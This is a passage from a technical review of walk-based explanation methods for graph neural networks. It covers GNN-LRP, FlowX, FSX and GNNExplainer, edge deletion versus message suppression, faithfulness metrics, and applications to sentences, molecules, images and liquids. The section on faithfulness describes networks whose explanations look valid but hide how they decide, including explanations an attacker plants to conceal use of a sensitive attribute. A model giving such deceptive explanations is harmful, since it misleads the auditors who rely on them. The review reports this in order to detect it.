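| Synthetic, GCN | 2.29 / 2.55 | 2.65 / 2.10 | 2.72 / 1.93 | 0.75 / 3.39 |
| Synthetic, GIN | 3.60 / 3.20 | 3.81 / 3.05 | 3.92 / 2.85 | 1.39 / 4.89 |
| Synthetic, spectral | 1.39 / 2.78 | 1.30 / 2.61 | 2.29 / 2.22 | 0.04 / 3.77 |
| Sentiment, GCN | 19.58 / 21.16 | 20.23 / 20.37 | 20.05 / 20.12 | 15.27 / 22.89 |
| SchNet, energy (scaled) | 10.39 / 5.44 | 10.41 / 5.43 | 10.47 / 5.39 | 8.00 / 7.97 |
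| SchNet, dipole moment | 0.87 / 0.40 | 1.01 / 0.28 | 1.09 / 0.26 | 0.38 / 0.61 |
| VGG-16 | 13.18 / 6.67 | not tested | 14.04 / 6.05 | 7.90 / 11.47 |

Walks did best in 13 of the 14 comparisons, and GNNExplainer did best at activating the sentiment network. Many of the differences are small. Except on the spectral network, GNNExplainer achieved at least 88% of the walks' improvement over a random order. On the spectral network, it achieved 56% for activation and 75% for pruning. That network also receives the square of the adjacency matrix, so a message can cross two edges in one layer, which may make the network harder to explain with single edges. The tables give no error margins, so a difference like 10.47 against 10.41 is hard to interpret.

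The benchmark gives better evidence about nodes than about edges. The node scores are sums of walk scores by starting node, so comparing the two changes only the level of detail and keeps the attribution rule fixed. Across LRP and gradient times input, walks did better than nodes in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception is activation of the synthetic GCN with gradient times input, where walks scored 1.86 and nodes 2.00. The edge comparison uses GNNExplainer, which differs from GNN-LRP in how it computes scores as well as in what it scores. The tables don't include edge scores made by summing the same walk contributions, which would directly test what is lost by scoring edges instead of walks.

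### FlowX and its layer-edge deletions

FlowX, a method by Gui and colleagues, removes layer edges and divides the effects among walks, because it is impossible to remove a single walk while leaving all the others in place. In each round, it removes all the layer edges one by one in random order. Each removal breaks some of the remaining walks, and FlowX splits the change in output equally among those walks. Every walk breaks exactly once per round, and 50 rounds give an approximate Shapley value.

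Equal splitting loses information even in a linear network. If v → a in layer 2 of the three-node example is removed first, the output drops by 2. Equal splitting then assigns 1 to each of the walks a → v → a → v and b → v → a → v, although they contribute 3 and −1. Averaged over all possible removal orders, the four walks score 2, 2, 0 and 0 instead of 3, 3, −1 and −1. The total is still 4, but no walk has a negative score.

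FlowX then refines these values. It records what each walk received at each step of the removal order, learns one weight per step, and uses the weighted sums as its final scores. One version, for necessary explanations, learns weights that make the original class as unlikely as possible when the important layer edges are masked out. Another, for sufficient explanations, keeps those edges and tries to preserve the prediction.

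Gui and colleagues compared FlowX with ten other methods on nine datasets, using GCNs and GINs. On the GINs, the necessary version of FlowX had clearly higher Fidelity+ than the other methods at all sparsity levels. The sufficient version had lower Fidelity− than most methods on nearly all datasets. The main exception was Graph-SST2, where RC-Explainer, a reinforcement-learning method, did better. Gui and colleagues suggest that one or two keywords are often enough to classify a sentence, which suits RC-Explainer because it starts with an empty explanation and adds to it.

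Part of this advantage comes from training the necessary version to minimise the same probability that Fidelity+ measures after removal. But the untrained version of FlowX also did better than most methods, so training doesn't explain all of the advantage.

A variant called FlowMask allows a closer comparison between walks and edges because it has the same training objective as GNNExplainer but learns one number per walk instead of one per edge. FlowMask did better on seven of the nine datasets for Fidelity+ and on six for Fidelity−. Gui and colleagues attribute this to the finer detail of walks. But FlowMask adds its walk scores into a mask with a separate value for every layer edge, while GNNExplainer uses the same value for an edge in every layer. The network only receives the layer-edge mask, so the gain could come from treating layers separately. A version of GNNExplainer with one mask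 per layer would control for this.

The main tests also compare all methods by their edge rankings. Gui and colleagues score an edge by adding up the contributions of all the walks that use it, which in a linear network gives the occlusion score. This sum discards whatever the walks show about routes, so the tests don't measure it.

The tests left out one informative baseline, Shapley values for edges. These generally differ from sums of Shapley values for finer parts, although the stated reason for the omission was that the two can be equal. In the three-node example, the edges' own Shapley values are 13/6, 1/6, 7/6 and 1/2. Treating each walk as a player and adding up the walks' values for each edge gives 5, 1, 2 and 2. The two methods can therefore rank edges differently, and a deletion test could have shown which ranking worked better.

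Gui and colleagues did score walks directly in another experiment, using a synthetic version of their traffic problem in which three flows of cars or bicycles cross a congested junction. They measured how much of the ranked list an explanation could leave out while still covering all the true flows, or all the edges in those flows. Walk-based methods could leave out more, but they had an advantage because there are fewer true walks to cover than edges in those walks. If the three walks use six different edges, a random ranking would leave out about 25% of the walks on average, but only 14% of the edges.

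Gui and colleagues also criticise GNN-LRP, arguing that methods based on gradient times input may be insensitive to a network's parameters. They cite a test in which researchers randomise the weights and check whether the explanation changes. The cited researchers did not test walks in graph networks, and Gui and colleagues do not report running the test on GNN-LRP. Some insensitivity would also be correct, because in a linear network with one feature per node, new weights multiply every walk contribution by the same factor, so the relative importance of the walks stays the same.

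### FSX: layer edges that lead to node scores

*FSX* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines messages inside the network with a game played on the input graph. The method first weakens the message on each edge in each layer, one at a time, by multiplying it by a factor between 0 and 1, and records the absolute change in the class score. Feng and colleagues use "message flow" to mean a single layer edge, whereas FlowX uses it to mean a complete walk.

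In a linear network, this sensitivity is the absolute value of the layerwise edge contribution, multiplied by a constant. If the factor is zero, the six layer edges that matter in the three-node example score 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The copy of b → v in layer 1, which contributes −2, gets the same score as four edges that contribute +2. The procedure runs the network once per layer edge, although the paper describes it as a single forward pass. Gradients would give the same ranking for a linear network in one backward pass.

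FSX keeps the top 20% of these layer edges, and the nodes and edges they touch form a small subgraph. The method then estimates a modified Shapley value for each node within this subgraph, which takes less time than using the whole graph. The value of a coalition is the network's class score on its nodes, multiplied by a factor that rises with the total sensitivity of the edges among them.

Feng and colleagues tested FSX with a three-layer GIN on two molecular and two text datasets. They report higher Fidelity+ than FlowX, GNNExplainer and two other methods, lower Fidelity− on most datasets, and much shorter run times. The paper also describes an advantage on synthetic datasets but doesn't list any such datasets. The results support using layerwise scores to narrow a search, but the test removes nodes, so it doesn't show which method ranks edges best.

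Removing a node is also ambiguous. Feng and colleagues describe it both as masking the node's features and as deleting the node from the graph. In the three-node example, setting b's feature to zero raises the output from 4 to 6, because walks from a can still pass through b. Deleting b lowers the output to 3. The two versions of the test would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether b supports the prediction.

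### Do gradients match deletions in trained networks?

In a linear network, the gradient of a layer edge equals the drop in output when that edge is deleted. He, Rafiey and colleagues tested how well this holds for GCNs, GATs and GINs with one to five ReLU layers. They used five node classification datasets (two citation networks and three sets of linked web pages) and three graph classification datasets (MUTAG, PROTEINS and Graph-SST2), for a total of 120 trained networks. For each network, they computed the cosine similarity between layerwise gradients and layerwise occlusion, then averaged it over layers and test examples. They present the results as plots and conclude that the equivalence holds for all three architectures.

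The shallow networks are an easy test. In a GCN with fixed edge weights and no activation function after the last layer, gradients and occlusion agree exactly in that layer. A one-layer network of this kind therefore always passes, and half of a two-layer network's average comes from a layer where agreement is guaranteed. The results for deeper networks matter more, especially in the early layers, where an average over all layers could hide a poor match.

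Some of the networks had also learned very little. Accuracy was 80% to 84% on Cora but 24% to 65% on the web-page datasets. Three of the deeper GATs for graph classification had an AUROC of 50%, which is no better than chance. Agreement between two explanations of such a network is weak evidence about networks that people would use.

Fading an edge out of every layer at once reversed the sign of few edge gradients in node classification but of almost all in graph classification. In node classification, sign changes became slightly more common as the networks became more nonlinear. For most networks, more gradients went from positive to negative than from negative to positive.

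If the gradient changes sign as an edge's weight is reduced, it can wrongly predict whether deleting the edge raises or lowers the output. Suppose that the walks using an edge once contribute −3 in total and those using it twice contribute 2. With weight ω on the edge, these walks add 2ω² − 3ω to the output. The gradient at ω = 1 is 1, which suggests that the edge supports the prediction. But the walks contribute −1 in total, so deleting the edge raises the output by 1. The gradient is −3 at ω = 0, so it goes from positive to negative as ω falls, like most of the sign changes in the experiment.

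It is unclear why the two kinds of task differ so much. The graph classifiers averaged over all nodes and used layer normalisation, which rescales a vector according to its own mean and spread. Normalisation makes a message's effect depend on everything else in the vector, so it could cause sign changes that have little to do with walks crossing an edge twice. Training the same graph classifiers without normalisation would help to separate its effect from that of repeated crossings.

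The sign changes also limit the theory that GNNExplainer keeps exactly the edges with positive gradients, because the theory assumes that each gradient keeps its sign throughout. On real data, GNNExplainer's masks still resembled a simple map of the positive gradients, with a similarity of 0.957 for one node in Cora. He, Rafiey and colleagues suggest that the penalties in GNNExplainer push mask values towards 0 or 1 before a sign change can matter. They also note that plain gradients often did better than more elaborate methods in earlier comparisons. This may be because GNNExplainer largely ignores gradient sizes.

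### Deleting an edge or silencing its message

*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes two operations that are both called deletion. Structural deletion removes the edge from the graph, and the network recomputes everything that depends on the graph, such as degrees and attention weights. Message suppression keeps the edge but sets its message to zero, so all the other weights stay the same.

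A node that averages messages of 5, 1 and 3 from three neighbours has a value of 3. Structural deletion of the edges that carry the 5 and the 1 raises the remaining edge's weight from 1/3 to 1, so the node's value is still 3 and the deleted edges look irrelevant. Message suppression on the same two edges leaves the remaining weight at 1/3, so the node's value falls to 1 and the edges look important.

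Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two operations always give the same output if every layer meets two conditions and the readout uses only the final node vectors.

- Adding a message of zero never changes the result of the aggregation.
- The weights on the surviving edges do not depend on which other edges are present.

The proof goes layer by layer. Both operations start from the same node features. If they agree up to some layer, the surviving messages and their weights are the same in the next one, and the extra zeros make no difference, so the operations agree there too. A GIN meets both conditions because it takes a plain sum. GCNs and GATs fail the second condition, and a network that takes plain averages fails the first because silenced messages still count in the denominator. On a small graph with untrained networks, the largest difference in class score was 0.605 for a GCN,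 0.715 for a GATv2, 0.410 for a network with averages, and zero for the two networks with sums.

Walk contributions match message suppression more closely than they match structural deletion, because they treat the degree scaling or attention weights as fixed. In a linear GCN, they give the exact effect of suppressing messages along any set of edges. Structural deletion also changes the contributions of walks that never used the deleted edge, because it changes the weights of other edges that meet the same nodes, as in the earlier two-layer GCN on the line 1–2–3.

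An explanation method can also build either operation into its scores. Di Mauro and colleagues ranked edges using integrated gradients, with a gate on each directed edge that opens gradually from 0 to 1. For one ranking, the gate acts before the network computes degrees or attention, so closing it imitates structural deletion. For the other, the gate acts on the finished message. They tested both rankings with both operations, removing the top 10% to 50% of directed edges in steps of 10 percentage points and measuring the area under the curve of output changes.

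The experiment covered nine graph classification datasets. It used 40 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, with ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers, and up to 50 test graphs were explained per network. All nine GIN combinations agreed as predicted, with class scores differing by less than 0.00001. Classifiers for one dataset had learned almost nothing, and excluding them left eight GCN and three GATv2 combinations to compare.

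In 10 of those 11, the relative performance of the two rankings depended on the operation used in the test, and the direction was the same for all ten seeds. In nine of the 11, each ranking did better when the test used the operation that had produced it. The table gives some of these effects as the average advantage in class score over the range of removals, calculated as the difference in area divided by 0.5. A negative value means the other ranking did better.

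| Dataset and network | Structural ranking's advantage under structural deletion | Message ranking's advantage under suppression |
|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 2.98 | 3.26 |
| Reddit-Binary, GCN | 1.14 | 1.36 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 1.78 | 0.44 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.22 | 2.49 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −1.10 | 0.57 |

A class score is the network's output before it is converted to a probability, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds of a class by about 2.7. The effects are therefore large for several GCNs and smaller for the GATv2 networks. In Synth-Dist, where the task is to tell whether two motifs are close together, the message ranking was better under both operations. In BA-2Motifs, the combined effect was positive with two layers and negative with three, four or five, a difference that can't be seen in the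 average.

Using probabilities or the margin over other classes changed some individual results. Removing both directions of an undirected edge together gave the expected pattern in all 11 combinations. This is more natural for molecules, because deleting only one direction leaves half of a chemical bond in the graph.

The results for GNNExplainer, whose usual implementation masks the finished message, were less clear. In seven of the 11 combinations, the same ranking had a reliably different deletion score under the two operations, but not always in the same direction. Di Mauro and colleagues also built a structural version, and each version did better under its own operation in only four combinations. Different random starts often produced weakly related rankings for the same graph, and running up to 1,600 optimisation steps in a pilot did not make the rankings consistent. Some published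 differences between GNNExplainer and other methods may therefore reflect its random start.

Di Mauro and colleagues say the choice of operation depends on the purpose. Structural deletion is the natural choice for predicting what would happen if a citation were missing from a dataset, while suppression is better suited to tracing which messages produced a given output. Their experiment covered only graph classification tasks, and the three GATv2 combinations were all molecular. The researchers also changed parts of the plan after an initial run that they discarded. A larger deletion score shows only that the output is more sensitive to those removals. Despite these limits, a comparison between walk and edge methods on a GCN or GAT is difficult to interpret unless the paper reports how the edges were removed.

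### Unfamiliar graphs

Removing half the bonds from a molecule leaves a graph that is chemically unrealistic and was not among those the network was trained on. If the output changes sharply, the removed bonds may have been important evidence, or the network may just respond erratically to unfamiliar input. *GInX-Eval* (2023) gives the example of a toxic molecule whose extracted explanations lie closer to non-toxic molecules than to toxic ones in the network's internal representation.

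In the *GInX-Eval* experiments, the ranking of explanation methods also changed between datasets and between ways of removing edges. Deleting edges outright penalised methods whose selected edges were disconnected, because messages could no longer travel between the pieces. The paper concludes that the unfamiliar graphs make it impossible to tell whether such inconsistencies come from the explanation methods or from the test.

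Message suppression avoids recomputing the weights, but Di Mauro and colleagues point out that it can still create combinations of values inside the network that never occurred in training.

*GInX-Eval* retrains the network on graphs with edges removed, so that the test graphs resemble its training data. But the retrained network may use different evidence. If either of two infected neighbours is enough for the right answer, a network trained without one of the edges can learn to rely on the other. Its accuracy then stays high, even if the original network depended entirely on the missing edge. Retraining therefore measures how much the remaining graph reveals about the label, not how the original network reached its prediction.

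Other proposals change the original network less or not at all. Di Mauro and colleagues report that *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) adds randomness to the evaluation, and that a later method, F-Fidelity, uses fine-tuning. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) judges explanations by whether they help networks generalise to unfamiliar data. This help is useful, but an explanation could provide it by pointing to the right evidence in the data even when the original network had used the wrong evidence.

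### When faithfulness measures disagree

Fidelity is one of several measures of faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the network's reasoning. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that these measures are not interchangeable, so an explanation can score well on one and badly on another. For example, selecting one of the two infected neighbours is ideal by Fidelity− but worthless by Fidelity+. A claim that one method is "more faithful" than another therefore needs to name the measure.

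A more serious problem is that an explanation can pass many of these tests while being unrelated to how the network decides. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) show that many self-explainable networks, which produce an explanation as part of each prediction, can give such explanations while predicting as well as possible. They also show that most faithfulness measures can miss this. An attacker can plant such explanations to hide the use of a sensitive attribute, and they can also arise in ordinary training.

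A deletion test could miss the problem in a hypothetical network with two parts. The first part processes the whole graph, chooses a class, and highlights one of two harmless nodes as a code for that class. The second part receives only the highlighted node and outputs the matching class. The prediction stays the same if the tester keeps that node and hides the rest from the second part, but is lost if the tester hides the node instead. Both results look ideal, even though the explanation contains none of the evidence that determined the class.

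Azzolin, Teso and colleagues propose a measure that reliably flagged these explanations in their experiments, both planted and natural ones. Walk contributions are harder to manipulate in this way, because the network computes its prediction before they are calculated and has no separate explanation to use as a code. They can still mislead for reasons that apply to any frozen network, such as units switching on or off after a deletion.

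## Walk explanations of language, molecule and image models

Researchers have also examined walk contributions directly in networks trained on sentences, molecules and photographs. They usually check whether the results agree with grammar or chemistry. Some findings required walks, but researchers could have reached others with scores for single words or edges.

### Combinations of words

Schnake and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Each word is a node, and the edges come from the sentence's parse tree, which joins grammatically related words. A two-step walk can visit up to three words. They explained the positive class score minus the negative class score, so a walk with a positive contribution is evidence for a positive review.

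In one example sentence, walks over "the best movies" contributed positively and walks over "boring pictures" negatively. A bag-of-words model, which ignores grammar and word order, served as a comparison. It is equivalent to a network with no message-passing layers, so every walk is a single word. In that model, "like" contributed positively even though "didn't" came before it, a mistake the GCN avoided.

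An edge score could show much of this. If the tree joins "didn't" and "like", a negative score on that edge would suggest that the network combines them. Walks add more for three-word phrases, where edge scores don't show whether the network uses the two edges together or separately.

The walks also helped explain errors. The GCN misclassified a sarcastic sentence as positive, and local phrases such as "more entertained" dominated the explanation. Schnake and colleagues conclude that the relevant walks were too local to capture the sarcasm. However, a two-step walk cannot link words more than two edges apart, whatever the network has learned, so the network's depth partly guarantees this result.

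In another sentence, "Hugh Grant" counted as positive evidence and "Sandra Bullock" as negative evidence. To search for such biases, Schnake and colleagues averaged walk contributions over the whole dataset. The most positive and most negative walks included sensible terms such as "wonderfully", "vulgar" and "dead weight", but the name "lewis" was also among the three most positive single words. Scores for single words would have been enough to find these names. Averaging can also rank a combination highly when it occurs only once, which may be why "charlie sorry" is among the most negative walks. Swapping the actors' names and running the network again would test the bias directly.

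### Amines, nitro groups and carbon rings

In their 2023 paper, Xiong and colleagues compared two molecules from the Mutagenicity dataset. Naphthalene consists of two fused carbon rings and is not mutagenic. The same rings with two amine groups (NH₂) form 1,4-naphthalenediamine, which is mutagenic. The ten walks that AMP-ave ranked highest for the diamine identified the amine group together with its aromatic ring, a combination that chemists know can cause mutations. For naphthalene, the top walks identified carbon rings as evidence against mutagenicity.

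The diamine is symmetrical, so every walk has a mirror image with the same contribution, and the top ten walks can represent as few as five patterns. The top ten also leave out evidence against mutagenicity. In the full set of walks, some carbons in the diamine counted against it.

Replacing the diamine's amine groups with hydrogen gives naphthalene, so if the network classifies both molecules correctly, its prediction must depend on the amines. This follows from the two predictions alone, without any explanation method. The walk explanation adds the claim that the amine matters in combination with the aromatic ring. Testing that claim would require molecules with an amine group but no aromatic ring.

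The 2022 paper by Xiong and colleagues gives a similar example with a nitro group (NO₂) attached to an aromatic ring. Walks showed strong joint contributions from carbon with nitrogen and from nitrogen with oxygen, which scores for single atoms could not capture. Both pairs of atoms are bonded, so edge scores might have shown them too.

### Bond energies and dipole moments

Schnake and colleagues trained a SchNet model with three message-passing layers on 110,000 molecules from QM9, a dataset of small organic molecules. One version predicted the energy needed to separate a molecule into atoms, with an average error of 0.015 electronvolts on 13,885 test molecules. For the explanation, they centred this energy around an average and set its sign so that molecules harder to break apart have higher values.

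Across 1,000 molecules, a bond's average contribution rose with its order. This agrees with chemistry, since higher-order bonds take more energy to break. SchNet receives atom types and distances but no bond types, so Schnake and colleagues conclude that it inferred the bond types from the data. This inference is not very difficult, because higher-order bonds are shorter. Carbon–carbon bonds measure about 1.54 ångströms (Å) when single, 1.34 when double and 1.20 when triple.

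This finding is an average score per bond, so it could probably have been obtained without walks. In the paper's example, the painkiller paracetamol, most of the important walks stayed on one atom or crossed a single edge.

A second version of SchNet predicted the dipole moment, which measures how far a molecule's positive and negative charges are separated. The network computes a vector μ and outputs its length. Taking the length is a nonlinear step that GNN-LRP cannot handle directly, so Schnake and colleagues explained a different output:

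$$\mu(\Lambda) \cdot \frac{\mu(\Lambda_0)}{\lVert \mu(\Lambda_0) \rVert}.$$

Here Λ₀ is the actual molecule, and the second factor is the fixed direction of its predicted dipole. At the actual molecule, this expression equals the dipole's length. But fixing the direction has the same drawback as freezing an activation pattern. For example, if two parts of a molecule contribute the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 4), their sum has length 5. Their scores are 1.8 and 3.2, but removing the first part lowers the length by only 1.

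Across 1,000 molecules, the contributions lined up with the positive and negative poles. For paracetamol, Schnake and colleagues also separated the walks by the number of edges they cover:

- Walks with no edges stay on one atom and reflect its type, especially how strongly it attracts electrons.
- One-edge walks mark the two poles and hint at smaller local dipoles.
- Two-edge walks form a complex pattern that is harder to locate in the molecule.
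- Three-edge walks appear to dampen the contributions of the one-edge walks.

Edge scores would hide the damping. If one-edge walks over a bond contribute 5 and longer walks through it contribute −2, the bond's score is 3, which doesn't show that the two effects oppose each other. The damping is therefore a better argument for walks than the bond energies are, but the evidence for it is a picture of one molecule. The scores in the picture are also raised to the power 0.7 to make the longer walks visible, so a score that is a hundredth of another appears about a twenty-fifth as large.

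### An arm and a dumbbell

The image classifier VGG-16, treated as a graph network on a grid, has far too many walks to list. Schnake and colleagues therefore recorded only where a walk enters and leaves each block of layers, and added up the scores of all the routes in between. They drew an arrow from each entry position to the average exit position, weighted by the scores.

For a photograph of a teapot, the arrows in block 3 followed local edges in the image. They converged on parts such as the handle and spout in block 4, and on the centre of the teapot in block 5. A second photograph showed an arm holding a dumbbell. Earlier research had found that the network uses the arm as evidence for "dumbbell", a shortcut that works because the two often appear together. The arrows for the arm and the dumbbell were separate in blocks 3 and 4, then met near the wrist in block 5.

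A heat map of important pixels could show that both objects matter, but not where the network combines them. Separate scores for each edge in each layer could also show where this happens, but a single score per edge for the whole network could not.

Some of the convergence may come from the shape of the grid. In block 5, the grid is 14 cells wide and a walk can move up to three cells in each direction. Near the border, more exit positions lie towards the centre than away from it, so the average arrow would point inwards even if all routes contributed equally. Repeating the analysis with random weights would show how much of the pattern the network learned. Covering the arm in the photograph would test whether the prediction depends on the arm.

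### Pairs and triplets in liquids and proteins

Some of the most detailed recent applications concern neural network potentials, which compute the energy of an arrangement of particles so that a simulation can work out how the particles move. Traditional formulas split the energy into terms for pairs of particles and sometimes larger groups, but a neural network gives only the total. In *Peering inside the black box by learning the relevance of many-body functions*, Bonneau, Lederer and colleagues (2025) used GNN-LRP to recover such terms.

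They represented each molecule of methane and water as a single bead, then trained two types of network, PaiNN and SO3Net, on each liquid. Adding up the contributions of walks that visit only two given beads gives a pair term, and doing the same for walks over three beads gives a triplet term. The printed formula for triplets also includes walks that visit only two of the three beads, but the near-zero triplet terms for methane suggest that the calculation excluded them. Negative terms lower the energy and stabilise the arrangement.

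In both liquids, the pair terms were strongly positive at short distances, which keeps the beads from overlapping. The triplet terms were close to zero for methane but substantial for water, and both types of network gave similar patterns. In water, the most stabilising triplets had angles of about 50 to 60 degrees. An edge score would have divided each triplet term among pairs of beads, so it could not have shown that the triplet terms differed between the liquids.

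Bonneau and colleagues also fitted a separate potential with only pair terms, and the results support the conclusion about the liquids. The potential reproduced the structure of methane but not the distribution of angles in water, so water needs more than pair terms at this level of detail. This evidence does not depend on the walk scores, but it does not confirm the size or sign of each triplet term in the networks.

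The total for a triplet can also hide opposing contributions. The study's preprint, *Peering inside the black box* (2024), separates triplet walks that stay at a bead for at least one step from those that move at every step. In water, the walks that stayed mostly destabilised the arrangement, while those that always moved stabilised it at the preferred angles.

The usual way to find pair and triplet terms is to compute Möbius interactions from isolated groups of beads. In a linear network, these interactions would match the walk terms, but for the trained networks, Bonneau and colleagues found them noisy and uninformative. They reasonably prefer the walk terms, which describe beads inside the liquid, because an isolated pair is unlike anything in the training data. However, since the two methods disagree, the walk terms do not predict the network's output on small groups.

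The analysis uncovered a probable flaw in the PaiNN model of methane, which had a few stabilising triplet terms at distances where molecules should repel each other. The SO3Net model lacked these terms, and the training data contained very few such arrangements. Simulations had looked normal, probably because the pair repulsion was about ten times stronger.

Bonneau and colleagues also studied NTL9, a protein fragment of 39 amino acids, representing each amino acid as one bead. In the folded protein, the stabilising pairs matched the contacts that hold its sheets and helix together. For two partly folded states, the scores indicated which parts had not formed correctly, in agreement with earlier simulations.

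Bonneau and colleagues then changed the type of a single bead to imitate a mutation. According to the scores, replacing leucine with the larger phenylalanine at position 30 destabilised the whole helix and affected sheet contacts that did not involve position 30. This goes further than explaining a fixed prediction because the input changed, but the reported result is a change in the scores, not in how readily the simulated protein folds. They chose both mutations at positions that the scores and earlier experiments had already marked as important. Mutations at low-scoring positions would have been a useful control.

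### Plausible explanations and reliable models

Esders, Schnake and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks*, compared walk scores with a model's behaviour in simulations. They defined the interaction strength of two atoms i and j as

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{\pi \text{ visits } i \text{ and } j} |R(\pi)|}{\sum_{\pi} |R(\pi)|},$$

where R(π) is the GNN-LRP score of walk π. Because of the absolute values, two walks with scores of 3 and −3 count as 6, although they cancel in the output.

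Among bonded pairs of atoms, two nitrogens had the strongest interactions in SchNet and the weakest in PaiNN, though both networks predict energy on QM9. Esders and colleagues could not say which ranking was more accurate, partly because chemistry has no single definition of the interaction strength between two atoms in a molecule. Someone who saw only one ranking could easily find a chemical reason for it.

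They also trained five versions of PaiNN on a 42-atom peptide and ran 30 simulations with each. A simulation failed if the energy left a set range, usually because an atom had broken away. The cutoff is the greatest distance at which two atoms exchange messages directly. The spread measures, in powers of ten, how much interaction strength varies among atom pairs the same distance apart.

| Layers | Cutoff (Å) | Force error (kcal/mol/Å) | Spread | Failed simulations |
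|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 22 of 30 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0 of 30 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0 of 30 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 4 of 30 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.33 | 1.70 | 11 of 30 |

The one-layer and two-layer networks had the same force error but very different failure rates. In the one-layer network, interaction strength stopped falling with distance beyond about 5 Å, which is chemically implausible. The five-layer network had an unusually large spread, which Esders and colleagues suggest may explain its failures.

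Another comparison used two three-layer networks with a cutoff of 15 Å, only one of which included a function that gradually weakens messages with distance. Their force errors were almost equal, at 0.163 and 0.159, but 1 of 30 simulations failed with the function and 24 of 30 failed without it. Without the function, interaction strength rose again at long distances.

These results are stronger evidence than agreement with chemistry alone, because they connect an implausible explanation to a practical failure that the test error did not reveal. But they cover only seven networks, and two different abnormalities account for the failures. The stable networks were not fully plausible either, since their interaction strengths fell roughly exponentially with distance instead of following the power law expected from physics. Part of that decay comes from the architecture, because the number of walks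 between two atoms falls exponentially with distance. A better test would be to choose a threshold in advance and use it to predict which new networks will fail.

The 15 Å cutoff is longer than the peptide, so every pair of atoms shares an edge and the comparison probably didn't need walks. With a more common cutoff of about 5 Å, distant atoms share no edge, so measuring their interaction requires walks.

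Bonneau and colleagues stress that relevance propagation divides up an output and does not measure how the output responds to changes in the input, so even a plausible score does not predict that response. Moving an atom does not cleanly test a molecular interaction either, because, as Esders and colleagues point out, it changes the atom's distance to several others at once and may produce an unrealistic molecule.

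The settings also affect how convincing an explanation looks. Schnake and colleagues used γ = 3 for the sentences. For the images, they started at 0.5 and halved it in each later block. With γ = 0, the arrows for the teapot were much noisier. According to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), the choice of propagation rule for each layer needs a justification. The teapot, the dumbbell and the two misread sentences were also hand-picked, so they cannot show how often the same patterns occur. Averages over 1,000 molecules or a whole set of reviews reduce that problem, but they still depend on the chosen rule.
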